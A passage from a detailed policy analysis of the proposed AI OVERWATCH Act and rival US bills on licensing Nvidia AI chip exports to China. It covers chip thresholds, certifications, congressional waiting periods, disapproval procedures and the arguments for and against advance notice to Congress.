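| New licences | None until 14 days after Commerce submits a strategy | None until 14 days after Commerce submits a strategy | None until 14 days after Commerce submits a strategy |
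| Earliest change to the chip thresholds | 18 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy |
| Role of Congress in changing them | None | Commerce consults two committees at least 30 days before | Commerce consults two committees at least 30 days before |

### Covered and restricted chips

All three versions would require a licence to send a "covered" chip to a country of concern. Each lists China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. H.R. 6875 also named Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The later texts dropped Venezuela and would let the Secretary of State add other countries under a US arms embargo.

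The requirement would depend on the buyer's ownership as well as its address. It would apply to an H200 bound for Singapore if the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Beijing. But it would not apply if a Singaporean company bought the chip and rented its computing power to that Beijing company, because no chip would pass to a Chinese-owned company. BIS's November 2026 rule covers some such arrangements.

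A chip is covered if BIS lists it under 3A090, or if it reaches any of these levels:

- a TPP of 4,800
- a TPP of 2,400 with a performance density of 1.6
- a TPP of 1,600 with a performance density of 3.2
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second
- a total of 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two kinds of bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory, and interconnect bandwidth is how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Both matter for AI because a chip often has to wait for data before it can calculate. The computing thresholds largely follow 3A090, but the bandwidth thresholds would also cover chips with modest computing power and fast memory.

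S. 4456 and the Mast amendment add a stricter tier of "restricted" chips, for which Commerce would have to refuse every licence. A covered chip is restricted if it has a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 21. It is also restricted if its maker first marketed it after 1 January 2026 and it meets any of the three computing thresholds for covered chips.

Both tiers cover only chips designed or marketed for data centres. A powerful gaming chip such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 could still need an export licence for China under the EAR, but Commerce would not have to notify Congress before granting it.

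### Classifying the H20, H200 and B200

Nvidia's published specifications are enough to place its main chips in these tiers. Nvidia advertises 72,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for a system of eight B200 chips, or 9,000 trillion per chip. That figure assumes sparsity, so the TPP calculation uses half of it, 4,500 trillion. Multiplying 4,500 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 36,000.

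| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Tier under S. 4456 | Could Commerce license it for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Covered | Yes, after notice and a wait |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Covered | Yes, after notice and a wait |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 8,000 | Restricted | No |

Press reports disagreed about whether the Act would cover the H20. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill covered any processor at least as capable as the H20, but Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reported that it preserved limits that let Nvidia ship the H20 to many Chinese buyers without a licence. The text supports Bloomberg Government, because although the H20 falls just short of every computing threshold, its memory bandwidth is nearly three times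 the bandwidth threshold. BIS needed a letter to control the H20 in 2025, but would not need one under the Act.

The H200 is not restricted, because its TPP is below 21,000, its density of about 19.4 is below 21, and Nvidia was already selling it before 2026. A chip must meet all three conditions, so if Nvidia launched one with identical specifications in 2027, Commerce would have to refuse every licence for it.

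The cut-off date would therefore stop Nvidia from making a slower version of a new chip for China, as it did with the H20. Half of a B200 would have a TPP of about 18,000, below 21,000, but would still be restricted as a new product. Nvidia could offer China new data-centre chips only if they fell below the much lower computing thresholds. A new chip as slow as the H20 would be covered but not restricted, because the restricted tier has no bandwidth test. Over time, the chips that Commerce could license for China would fall further behind those on sale elsewhere.

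### What Commerce would have to certify

Before approving a licence for a covered chip, Commerce would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application and the proposed licence, including the quantity, the end user and any conditions. There is no minimum order size, so an order for one H20 would require the same documents as an order for 100,000 H200s. Commerce would also have to consult the other departments that review export licences, and it could not avoid these requirements by issuing a general licence for a whole class of sales.

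S. 4456 and the Mast amendment also require Commerce to make four certifications:

- The sale has enforceable mechanisms to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly.
- The sale will not harm the US defence industrial base, including the supply of chips and parts such as high-bandwidth memory to American buyers.
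- The sale will not harm US technological leadership or the US lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.
- The sale will not harm US national security.

For sales to large Chinese technology companies, the certification about the buyer would be the hardest to make. Commerce would have to state that the US government has "no information" indicating that the buyer supports those capabilities. Lawfare's discussion of the H200 rule noted that the Defense Department has identified Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company". If Commerce took the wording seriously, it could hardly approve a sale to Tencent, even though the H200 is not a restricted chip. The requirement also covers the future, which Commerce cannot know.

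The bill doesn't say how much a sale would have to reduce the US lead in computing power to prevent Commerce from making the certification. Suppose the United States had computing power equal to 10 million H200s and China had the equivalent of 2 million, a US lead of 5 to 1. If Nvidia then sold China another 100,000, the lead would fall to about 4.8 to 1. On a literal reading, Commerce could almost never make the certification, because almost any sale reduces the lead. A Commerce Department that wanted to allow the sale would probably argue that so small a change is not an "adverse" impact.

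Commerce would have to include the analysis behind each certification, along with an assessment of how the sale would affect the US position in AI models, cloud services and chips. That assessment could contain a separate view from the Director of National Intelligence, so the committees might learn before the sale if intelligence analysts disagreed with Commerce about a buyer.

H.R. 6875 was stricter on supply. Commerce would have had to certify that enough important components were available to meet all American demand, which would be very difficult during a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. But the bill did not require a general certification on national security, or a statement that the government had no adverse information about the buyer.

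Banks's July summary of the Senate defence bill describes different certifications from April's version, which would require Commerce to vouch for the buyer's past and future conduct. Under the July description, Commerce would certify that a sale would not undermine US supply, divert manufacturing capacity abroad, break existing controls on buyers and uses, or help unauthorised people gain remote access to the chips. A sale to Tencent might meet that standard if no existing control prohibited it.

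Under the three earlier texts, Commerce "may not" issue a licence until 30 days after the committees receive the certification, so it would have no authority to approve a licence without it. This is stronger than the present duty to give notice of amendments to the EAR, which contains no such condition. Still, the committees could not reject a certification they thought was wrong.

### When could Commerce approve a licence?

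The later texts lengthen the wait around Congress's summer recess. If Commerce sends the committees its notice between 10 July and 7 September, it must wait 60 days instead of 30.

| Commerce notifies the committees | Required wait | Earliest approval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 30 days | 8 August |
| 10 July | 60 days | 8 September |
| 7 September | 60 days | 6 November |
| 8 September | 30 days | 8 October |

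If Commerce missed the July cut-off by one day, the earliest approval date would be a month later. From 10 August onwards, however, Commerce could approve a licence sooner by holding the file until 8 September. Notice on 20 August, for example, would allow approval from 19 October, while notice on 8 September would allow it from 8 October. If Commerce waited, the committees would have 30 days with the file, mostly in a month when Congress normally sits, so they might not object.

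These are minimum periods. Commerce would not have to approve a licence when the period ended, and it could wait longer if a committee asked. But neither committee could extend the period by itself.

### How Congress could block a licence

S. 4456 would give Congress much more detailed notice than it now receives and a waiting period in which to examine a licence, but no special way to stop it. Members who objected would have to persuade Commerce or pass an ordinary law.

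The Mast amendment adds that Commerce may not issue the licence if Congress "enacts a joint resolution prohibiting" the sale within 30 days of the notice. The resolution could name the buyer and give the number and type of chips, but it could not disclose anything else from the licence file, such as the price.

The 30-day limit for a blocking resolution does not change in summer. If Commerce notified the committees on 10 July, it could not approve the licence until 8 September. A blocking resolution would have to become law before 9 August, so the clause would be of no use during the second month of the wait.

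Congress would have less than the full first month to pass the resolution, because the Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. Congress would have to pass it by about 27 July, 17 days after the notice, to be sure of a decision before the deadline. A president who used all ten days and then vetoed it would leave Congress almost no time to override the veto.

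The clause would also give Congress little new power, since Congress can already pass a law prohibiting a sale at any time, including after the 30 days. A disapproval clause is useful mainly when a fast-track procedure forces a vote, and the Mast amendment has no such procedure. Committee leaders could ignore a resolution until the deadline passed, and senators could filibuster it.

H.R. 6875 included a fast-track procedure for resolutions. The Senate would have used the procedure it uses for arms sales. In the House, a motion to take up a resolution would have had priority only after the Foreign Affairs Committee had reported it, so the committee's chair could still have prevented a House vote.

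Even with a fast track, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. The more recent texts would require Commerce to refuse sales of the B200, so Congress would need to act only if it wanted to block a sale of a less powerful chip, such as the H200, that the administration was prepared to certify.

### Existing licences and the pause on new ones

All three texts would end existing licences for covered chips on the day the Act became law. If Nvidia had a licence to ship 100,000 H200s to a Chinese company and had shipped 40,000, it would lose the right to send the other 60,000. The Act would not require anyone to return the chips already in China.

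Licences for China were being debated when Congress drafted the defence bill. In November 2026 Mast used his powers under ECRA to publish information from licence applications for Nvidia's and AMD's chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

Commerce would have to deny every licence application for a covered chip until 14 days after it gave Congress a strategy, so it could not immediately replace the cancelled licences. Later versions of the bill call this the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy and would require Commerce to deny each such application within one business day.

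The strategy would set out how the United States could win the "artificial intelligence race" and estimate how many advanced chips China can make for itself. It would also address whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips, which is a central question in the argument over exports.

The texts do not give Commerce a deadline for the strategy, so an administration that opposed sales could prolong the pause by not finishing it, while one that favoured sales would have reason to hurry. If Commerce submitted the strategy on 1 March 2027, it could start considering applications on 15 March. If it sent one to the committees that day, it could approve the licence on 14 April at the earliest, 44 days after submitting the strategy. Sales would probably resume later than that, since the certifications would take time to prepare.

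### Changing the thresholds

A fixed list of chips would soon go out of date, but if BIS could change the thresholds freely, it could remove the H200 from the list and avoid the notice requirement. S. 4456 and the Mast amendment deal with this by freezing the definitions for 24 months after Commerce submits the strategy.

BIS could then change them only if the change would not harm national security. At least 30 days before the change took effect, Commerce would have to consult House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking and send them an updated strategy. The Operating Committee for Export Policy, a group of officials from several departments that normally deals with disputed licences, would also have to approve the change by majority vote.

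The vote could constrain Commerce more than the consultation. Commerce chairs the Operating Committee and ordinarily makes the committee's licensing decisions after hearing from the other departments. The voting members are Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, so Commerce would need the support of two other departments to change a threshold. The congressional committees could object during the consultation, but they would not have a vote, and Commerce would not have to accept their advice.

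The freeze limits BIS more when it loosens rules than when it tightens them. If BIS amended the EAR in 2027 so that 3A090 began at a TPP of 16,000, just above the H200's, the H200 would still need a licence under the Act, because the statute sets its own threshold of 4,800. Changing how TPP is calculated would not remove that requirement either, because the Act uses the formula in force on 1 January 2026. But if BIS added a slower chip to 3A090, the Act would cover it immediately, because it covers everything under that entry. BIS could not move a chip into the Act's restricted tier by amending 3A090, because the statute also sets the thresholds for that tier.

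Press reports of a two-year ban on the most advanced chips probably refer to the freeze. S. 4456's prohibition on licences for restricted chips has no end date of its own. Once the freeze ends after 24 months, however, BIS could change which chips are restricted, for example by raising the TPP threshold from 21,000 to 40,000. The B200, at 36,000, would then become an ordinary covered chip, and Commerce could license it for China after notice and a waiting period.

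President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. Under the 24-month freeze, his administration could change the thresholds only if Commerce submitted its strategy by 20 January 2027. With an 18-month freeze, like that in H.R. 6875, Commerce would have until July 2027. The six-month difference could determine which president can relax the limits. The original bill did not require Commerce to consult Congress about changing the thresholds, although ECRA's general notice requirement would have applied if BIS amended the EAR to change them.

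### An exemption for trusted American companies

The Act would also make it easier to export chips to some countries. American companies that BIS designated as "trusted" could send covered chips, including restricted chips, abroad without the licences that the EAR now require, as long as the companies kept ownership and control of them. The exemption would not apply to Hong Kong, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including mainland China.

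For example, an American cloud company normally needs a licence to install B200s in its own data centre in the United Arab Emirates, but a company with trusted status would not. It would have to meet security standards, carry out annual audits or attestations, and check its customers' identities. Investors in countries of concern could own no more than 10 percent of it, and it could keep no more than half of its computing power outside the United States.

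Congress would receive no notice of these shipments, because Commerce would not issue licences for them. BIS would have 90 days to write the rules for trusted status, and the standards it chose would determine how many exports were exempt from individual review.

### The defence bill of 8 December 2026

Lawmakers added a version of the Act to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill of more than 4,000 pages that also covers forests and water projects. They were able to include it because Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the week before, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Support had grown in both parties as Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company's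 chips had been diverted to China. The bill also includes the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment.

The ban is the best-documented part of the new version. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) cited Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for the next 18 months. The B200 is a Blackwell chip. The Business Times put the length at "at least 18 months". If the bill became law in late December 2026 and an 18-month period began then, it would end in late June 2028, almost seven months before Trump's term ends. If the period began with the strategy, as the freeze in the earlier texts does, any delay by Commerce would make the ban longer.

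The coverage is less clear about how much power Congress would gain over other chips. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the bill would "give Congress power over advanced chip exports", which could mean either a right to be notified or a power to block sales. Neither report mentions a disapproval resolution, the cancellation of existing licences or the consultation on thresholds. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks, the Senate's July version still required Commerce to certify sales of less advanced chips to Congress and prohibited blanket approvals.

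When the text of the annual defence bill came out on 8 December, the House expected to vote on it as soon as that week, and The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the chip controls within days. The Senate would have to pass the same text before it could go to the president. Trump could block the controls only by vetoing the whole bill. He vetoed an annual defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

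## Three views of advance notice

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban the sale of the most powerful chips to China and require officials to tell Congress before licensing the sale of others. Supporters of the notice requirement expect officials to drop some sales rather than defend them before a committee. Some critics expect a determined president to send the notice, wait 30 days and approve the sale anyway, so they want Congress to ban sales or vote on each one. Other critics, including much of the chip industry, think the requirement would hurt American companies by delaying sales and would draw Congress into decisions that belong to the executive.

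These positions overlap. Mast and Warren, for example, both back versions of the Act that ban some chips and require notice for the rest.

### Notice as a real check

Mast argues for the Act by comparing the exports it covers to foreign arms sales, which Congress has reviewed since 1976. "When an export shifts America's military advantage, Congress needs to have that oversight," he said in February 2026, according to The Ripon Society (2026), a Republican policy organisation. Young Kim, a Republican co-sponsor, gave a more modest reason when the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced the bill, saying that review would help ensure that the United States did not "unintentionally fuel" China's military ambitions. On that reasoning, Congress can use notice to catch honest mistakes, because committee staff may know something about a buyer that Commerce has missed.

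Supporters want Congress to see individual licences because a published rule reveals only which chips Commerce might allow China to buy, not who would get them. After his committee approved the bill, Mast objected to two buyers, Alibaba and Tencent, which he called "Chinese military companies". The lobbying group FDD Action is affiliated with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a tough policy towards China. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) backed the bill because Congress could "review proposed licenses" and because Commerce would have to certify that American customers were not losing chips to Chinese ones. In June, FDD Action (2026) publicised a coalition letter that asked Congress to treat exports of advanced AI chips as foreign military sales.

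Khawam argues that notice could change decisions even though Congress can rarely block a sale the president wants, because the administration would have to spend political capital on every controversial sale. Officials would have to write down why a sale to Tencent was safe, and members could question them about it in a hearing. If the chips later turned up in a military laboratory, Commerce would have to explain a certification it had signed. An official who foresees this may reduce the order, add conditions or never propose the sale.

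Political scientists know this effect as "anticipated reactions", a term that Carl Friedrich introduced in the 1930s. Friedrich observed that people with power often get their way without doing anything, because others adjust in advance to what they expect. A small calculation shows how this could work for chips. Let V be the value of a sale to the administration, C the political cost of defending it, D the cost of the delay and p the chance that Congress blocks it. The administration goes ahead only if

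(1 − p) × V > C + D

Even if the president's veto reduces p to zero, the sale must still be worth more than C + D. Suppose the burden of defending a sale (C) is 4 units and the burden of delay (D) is 1. The administration would drop a sale worth 3 units and go ahead with one worth 20. Notice would therefore stop sales that officials care little about, but rarely one that the president had personally promised.

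Congress also has to find out which sales deserve its attention. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguished two ways of watching an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress examine samples of the agency's work to look for trouble. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let outsiders spot bad decisions and complain about them. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members sensibly prefer fire alarms because outsiders do most of the searching, and members can concentrate on decisions that bother someone and take credit for fixing them. A Congress that holds few hearings may therefore be supervising an agency better than it appears to be.

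In 1987 McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast extended the argument to administrative procedure. They reasoned that if an agency has to announce its plans and wait, it cannot present politicians with a finished policy that people already depend on. This applies strongly to chips, because even if Congress cancels a licence, it cannot recover 100,000 H200s that Nvidia has already delivered.

The fire alarm model, which relies on affected parties to complain, fits less well. When an agency tightens a rule, the companies it hurts usually complain. But a licence for H200s benefits both Nvidia and its customer, and the competing buyers and national security groups that might object do not know about it, because Commerce keeps licence files confidential. Under the Mast amendment of June 2026, a member of Congress could tell them by introducing a resolution that named the buyer and the number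 of chips. Such a resolution would have so little chance of becoming law that publicity might be its main use.

Khawam also doubts whether the arms sales model would transfer. In arms sales, the State Department consults the committees in confidence before it sends formal notice. If they object, it can withdraw the proposal without embarrassing itself or the buyer. This custom survives because the State Department avoids public fights and the committees get real influence without having to organise a vote. Neither the Arms Export Control Act nor the AI OVERWATCH Act requires such talks. Khawam questions whether they would develop with an administration that opposes the purpose of the AI OVERWATCH Act, and writes that legislation "cannot compel good faith".

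### Notice as too weak

People who consider notice too weak first point out that Congress needs two-thirds majorities to override a veto. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the law on which Mast modelled his bill, and none of them stopped a sale.

They also doubt that a certification would mean much. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants the United States to stop exporting AI chips to China. According to Khawam, McGuire concluded from the January 2026 rule that no policy could allow these sales and also be enforceable and protect national security. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found "significant verification challenges" in the same rule, since a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. If they are right, the Act's certifications have the same weakness, because Commerce would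 be assuring Congress about conduct it could not reliably check.

This is more serious because the sales could be very large. The January rule capped shipments of each chip to China at 50 percent of its US sales. Khawam reports that even this limit would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice as many as Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026. McGuire, cited by FDD Action, estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. The largest sales are also likely to be the ones that a president values most and will defend despite the political damage, and one of them could outweigh many small sales that notice had deterred.

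Sales have so far been well below these figures. Nvidia has said that the H200 licences Commerce granted in May 2026 attracted little interest, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The company reported that H200 sales in China were less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter. But demand could rise quickly if the Chinese government, which has discouraged purchases, allowed them.

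Warren argued for legislation in September 2026, while the Chinese leader Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. She said that Congress should set AI export policy by law, and that the administration should not settle it in talks with China with technology executives taking part. A waiting period alone would not satisfy this concern, because the president could still offer Xi H200s in a trade deal as long as Commerce gave notice before issuing the licences. If Congress had banned the chips, the president could not offer them unless the law was changed first.

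Congress has to pass a ban only once, whereas under a disapproval procedure it has to pass a new resolution for every sale it wants to block. But passing even one law is difficult. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. The president could veto a ban as well as a resolution of disapproval, though a veto is less likely if Congress can attach the ban to a bill that the president is reluctant to reject.

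Khawam also warns that inertia may keep a ban in force after the technology and politics that led Congress to write it have changed and the reasons for it have gone. He sees a strong case for notice and review even for the most powerful chips, with informal holds and no emergency waiver. Supporters of a ban can point out that the danger of excessive rigidity is limited here, because Khawam himself cannot think of a plausible emergency in which the United States would need to rush advanced chips to China.

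### A vote on every sale

Another way to strengthen Congress's hand is to require its approval for each sale. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, proposed this in the *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). "CCP" stands for the Chinese Communist Party. A draft dated 22 August 2025 sets out four steps:

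1. Commerce reviews the proposed export with the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State and the Director of National Intelligence. They consider six factors, including the risk of military use, the risk of human rights abuses and whether China could get comparable chips in similar volumes elsewhere.
2. Commerce may approve the export only if it determines, in coordination with the others, that the export serves US national security and foreign policy interests.
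3. Within 30 days of that determination, Commerce sends Congress a report on the chip, the recipient, the intended use and the reasons for approval.
4. The export may go ahead only if Congress enacts a joint resolution "specifically approving" it.

The draft sets no deadline for Congress to act. If Congress does nothing, the sale never takes place.

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to Alibaba and the president supports the sale. Opponents would eventually need two-thirds of each chamber to stop it under a disapproval procedure, but would need to win in only one chamber under Krishnamoorthi's draft. The draft has no fast-track procedure, so a committee chair could leave the resolution off the agenda. If it reached the Senate floor, 41 senators could block it with a filibuster.

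Few sales would probably get through this process, so the proposal is close to a ban with a route for exceptions. Supporters might welcome that. The draft also partly addresses Khawam's worry about inertia, because it would expire three years after enactment and Congress would then have to decide whether the policy still made sense. The workload is a more practical difficulty, because Congress would have to pass a law for each sale, even the routine ones it wanted to allow, as it once had to do for suspended deportations.

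The draft exempts chips for US embassies and consulates in China, chips that were lawfully exported there and need repair or replacement, and exports for humanitarian purposes "as determined by the Secretary of Commerce". An administration that wanted to avoid a vote could try to stretch the humanitarian exemption, for instance by applying it to a large order from a Chinese hospital network.

It also treats ownership differently from the AI OVERWATCH Act. Outside China, it covers only buyers that the Chinese government or Communist Party owns or controls, or that act on their behalf. A private Chinese company could therefore argue that it did not need Congress's approval to buy H200s for a data centre in Malaysia. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require notice for the same purchase if the company had its headquarters in China.

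The draft's technical limits show how easily such a law can go wrong. It covers chips with a TPP of more than 2,400 or "a performance density of 1.6 or more". The EAR always combine density with a minimum TPP, but under the draft density is enough by itself, and there is no exclusion for phones or gaming computers. A phone processor that performs 35 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 35 × 8 = 280, a small fraction of the H20's. If it measures 100 square millimetres, its density is 280 ÷ 100 = 2.8, well above the limit. Read literally, the draft would require an act of Congress before anyone sent that processor to a Chinese factory for assembly into phones. This was presumably a mistake, but only Congress could correct it once the bill became law.

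### Notice as harmful

In January 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's top adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, endorsed a post on X attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, adding the word "Correct". According to Reuters, the post claimed that Trump's opponents and former staff of Presidents Obama and Biden were orchestrating the bill to undermine Trump's authority. Mast told Axios (2026) that it was not his job "to be a yes-man" to Sacks or Jensen Huang, and that he would give the president the soundest advice he could.

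Khawam summarises a more substantial argument from Sacks, about the sales themselves. Sacks argues that if Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they will buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon, which can then use the money to improve their products. Allowing the sales gives that revenue to US companies and preserves some US government leverage over Chinese AI. Someone who accepts this has reason to oppose any procedure that makes such sales harder. Nvidia made a similar point to Axios, saying that America should want its industry to compete for "vetted and approved commercial business".

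Industry groups worry especially about delay. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026), Flynn told the Senate Banking Committee that the threat of slow licensing, "whether actual or perceived", could make foreign customers reconsider American suppliers. He represents the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. *Trump’s America First Dealmaking on AI Export Controls* (2026), a Townhall column, argued that the Act would slow decisions on new chips and undermine US progress in AI.

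The Act would also give BIS more paperwork, since even a single H20 would need a full set of certifications. ITI (2025) had already warned in a letter on the GAIN AI Act that extra licensing complexity would strain the bureau's limited resources. Flynn supported a proposal to increase BIS's budget by $215 million, or about 90 percent, and Congress could address the problem by directing some of that money to reviewing chip licences.

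Mario Ottero of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, made a broader economic argument in *Say no to veto* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Leading American chipmakers earn roughly two-thirds of their revenue abroad, and Nvidia alone spent more than $12 billion on research and development in 2025. Ottero argued that foreign sales fund the research that keeps these companies ahead, so if Congress reduced those sales, they would invest less and might eventually lose their lead.

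This is a better argument against closing large markets than against requiring notice. The two-thirds figure includes sales to every foreign country, while the Act's notice requirement covers only China and a few other countries. Nvidia also sells so few H200s in China now that a 30-day delay would cost it little. The cost would rise if Chinese demand recovered, particularly if Huawei could deliver immediately while Nvidia's customers had to wait.

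Ottero also expects political uncertainty to affect customers in countries the notice requirement does not cover. If Congress got involved in individual export decisions, allies might decide American suppliers were unreliable and design their products without American parts. The Act would make it easier for trusted American companies to install chips in allied countries, which should reassure some customers. But an Indian company planning a data centre for the next ten years might still wonder which countries Congress would add later.

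Opponents also distrust Congress's judgement on technical matters. Flynn said that Congress should not "play BIS's role" by fixing the details of export controls in law for years and trying to predict how technology will develop. The phone processor in Krishnamoorthi's draft illustrates the risk. Advance notice avoids that problem because Commerce still makes the decision, but it could introduce political considerations. A committee leader might delay a sale to gain a concession on an unrelated issue, or support one because the manufacturer employed people in a politically important district.

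ITI wrote to the armed services committees in September 2026 asking them to remove the Act and two related bills from the defence bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). ITI called an 18-month period in the Act "an eternity". This apparently refers to the ban on the most powerful chips. Axios described it as the review period for licences, but the waiting period in the published texts is 30 or 60 days. Like Flynn's testimony, this complaint is mainly about fixed limits in a statute, so someone could accept it and still support notice.

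The technology industry is divided on the question. The AI developer Anthropic supports the three bills and left ITI over its lobbying against them. Khawam observes that both sides have a commercial interest, because chipmakers profit from sales to China and American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips.

The White House's position has been unclear. Semafor reported in August 2026 that the White House opposed the bills, but Axios reported the following month that they had entered the Senate's defence package after "technical assistance" from the White House. Officials can give such assistance to make a text workable even if the president does not support it.

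### Secrets and stockpiling

If Nvidia's licence application to sell to Alibaba leaked, AMD could learn what price it had to beat, and Alibaba's competitors could estimate how much computing power it was about to gain. The risk grows as more people handle the file. Information from applications can also be disclosed lawfully. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Mast has already used his powers under ECRA to publish information from applications for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. However, committee leaders can already request these files, so the Act would not create a new kind of access. It would increase the amount of sensitive information in Congress by sending them every file automatically.

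Advance warning can also defeat the purpose of a new restriction, because buyers stockpile before it starts. In October 2023 BIS announced stricter chip limits about a month before they were due to take effect. Within a week the government told Nvidia that the limits on its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately.

Confidential notice to two committees would be less risky than a public announcement, but a leak could have the same result. The argument does not apply to the AI OVERWATCH Act's notice requirement, which covers sales that Commerce wants to approve.

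Ottero considers the existing arrangements sufficient because Congress can already hold hearings, receive classified briefings and use other forms of review. A White House spokesman told Roll Call that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Supporters of advance notice would reply that hearings usually take place after Commerce has acted, and that a committee can ask for a briefing beforehand only if it knows a decision is coming.

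### The constitutional objection

Opponents also argue that the Act would interfere with the president's power over foreign affairs. Article II of the Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives the office a leading role in diplomacy. A president negotiating with Xi may want to offer chip sales in return for, say, Chinese exports of rare earth minerals. If Congress can delay the chip sales for 30 days, China may doubt that the president can deliver them. A White House ally asked Axios whether Mast really wanted to put foreign policy "in the hands of whichever party is in control of Congress".

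The executive branch has recently made similar objections to other notice requirements. The House's defence bill for 2027 would have required 60 days' notice to Congress before certain changes to regional military commands. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) objected that this "infringes on the President's role as Commander in Chief". When Trump signed the previous defence act, he wrote in the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025) that duties to notify Congress before certain military or diplomatic actions apply only when notice is "feasible" and consistent with his constitutional powers. He also claimed authority to withhold information that could harm national security, foreign relations or the executive's internal deliberations.

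Neither document mentioned chip exports, but the same reasoning could affect the AI OVERWATCH Act after it became law. An administration might send Congress a certification about a buyer but withhold the analysis behind it on the grounds that it was part of internal deliberations. Or it might decide that notice was not feasible during an urgent negotiation and issue the licence at once.

Supporters reply that the president controls exports only because Congress has delegated part of its own power over foreign commerce. If Congress can ban chip sales completely, it should be able to allow them on the condition that Commerce waits 30 days. Commanding troops is different, because the Constitution gives that role to the president directly.

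Khawam adds several precedents. The law on arms sales has required notice to Congress for about 50 years, and no court has struck down its system of review. The law also bans arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism, and the president can waive the ban only after notifying Congress. In the defence act for 1999, Congress responded to concerns about China by reversing an administration's liberalisation of commercial satellite exports. It moved control over them from Commerce to the State Department, which applied stricter rules.

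Congress has the better argument on the central question of whether it can make Commerce wait. The objection is more plausible when it concerns information, because presidents of both parties have long claimed a right to keep some intelligence and internal advice from Congress. A future dispute is more likely to be about how much Commerce must disclose than about the waiting requirement.

### Four disputed questions

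Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact, which earlier uses of notice and review can help to answer.

Supporters of advance notice think officials make different decisions when they have to wait, but the evidence is hard to interpret. If Congress never blocks a sale, officials may be ignoring Congress, or they may be avoiding every sale that it would block. Political scientists faced the same problem in the 1980s. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued in 1983 that a committee might hold few hearings because an agency was already doing what the committee wanted. Terry Moe objected in 1987 that they had not ruled out other explanations. More useful evidence would be a proposal that officials withdrew or changed after a committee objected, or a shift in their behaviour when the waiting period became longer or shorter. Researchers can look for such a shift in computer export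 limits after 1997, because Congress changed the length of the wait.

People who want a ban say that Congress can almost never block a decision the president supports, whereas Ottero warns that the Act would give Congress "veto power" over licences. If Congress has no realistic chance of passing a resolution over a veto, notice can work only through delay, publicity and the threat of retaliation, such as a smaller budget or a stricter law. If Congress can sometimes win, even a rare defeat for the president might make officials more cautious. Arms sales provide the longest record on whether Congress can block such decisions.

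The effect of congressional inaction may also matter. If Congress did nothing, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Commerce issue the licence after the waiting period, while Krishnamoorthi's draft would keep the prohibition in place. People who want a vote on every sale think this difference is decisive, because Congress has such difficulty passing legislation. Supporters of notice think it matters less, since they expect most of the influence to come before any vote. The rules for lifting sanctions on Russia and Iran are a useful comparison, because Congress tried to keep existing restrictions in place while it reviewed a president's plan to relax them.

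Finally, the executive may be able to reach the same result without triggering the duty to notify. A law that requires notice of licences does not cover a decision to stop enforcing a rule, and one that requires notice of amendments to the EAR does not cover instructions sent to Nvidia by letter. The administration could also let Chinese companies rent chips abroad instead of buying them. If such alternatives are easy to use, supporters have overestimated the benefits of notice, and opponents its harms. A ban would have some of the same gaps, because Commerce would still interpret its definitions and decide which violations to pursue.

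## Does a waiting period change decisions? Computer export limits after 1997

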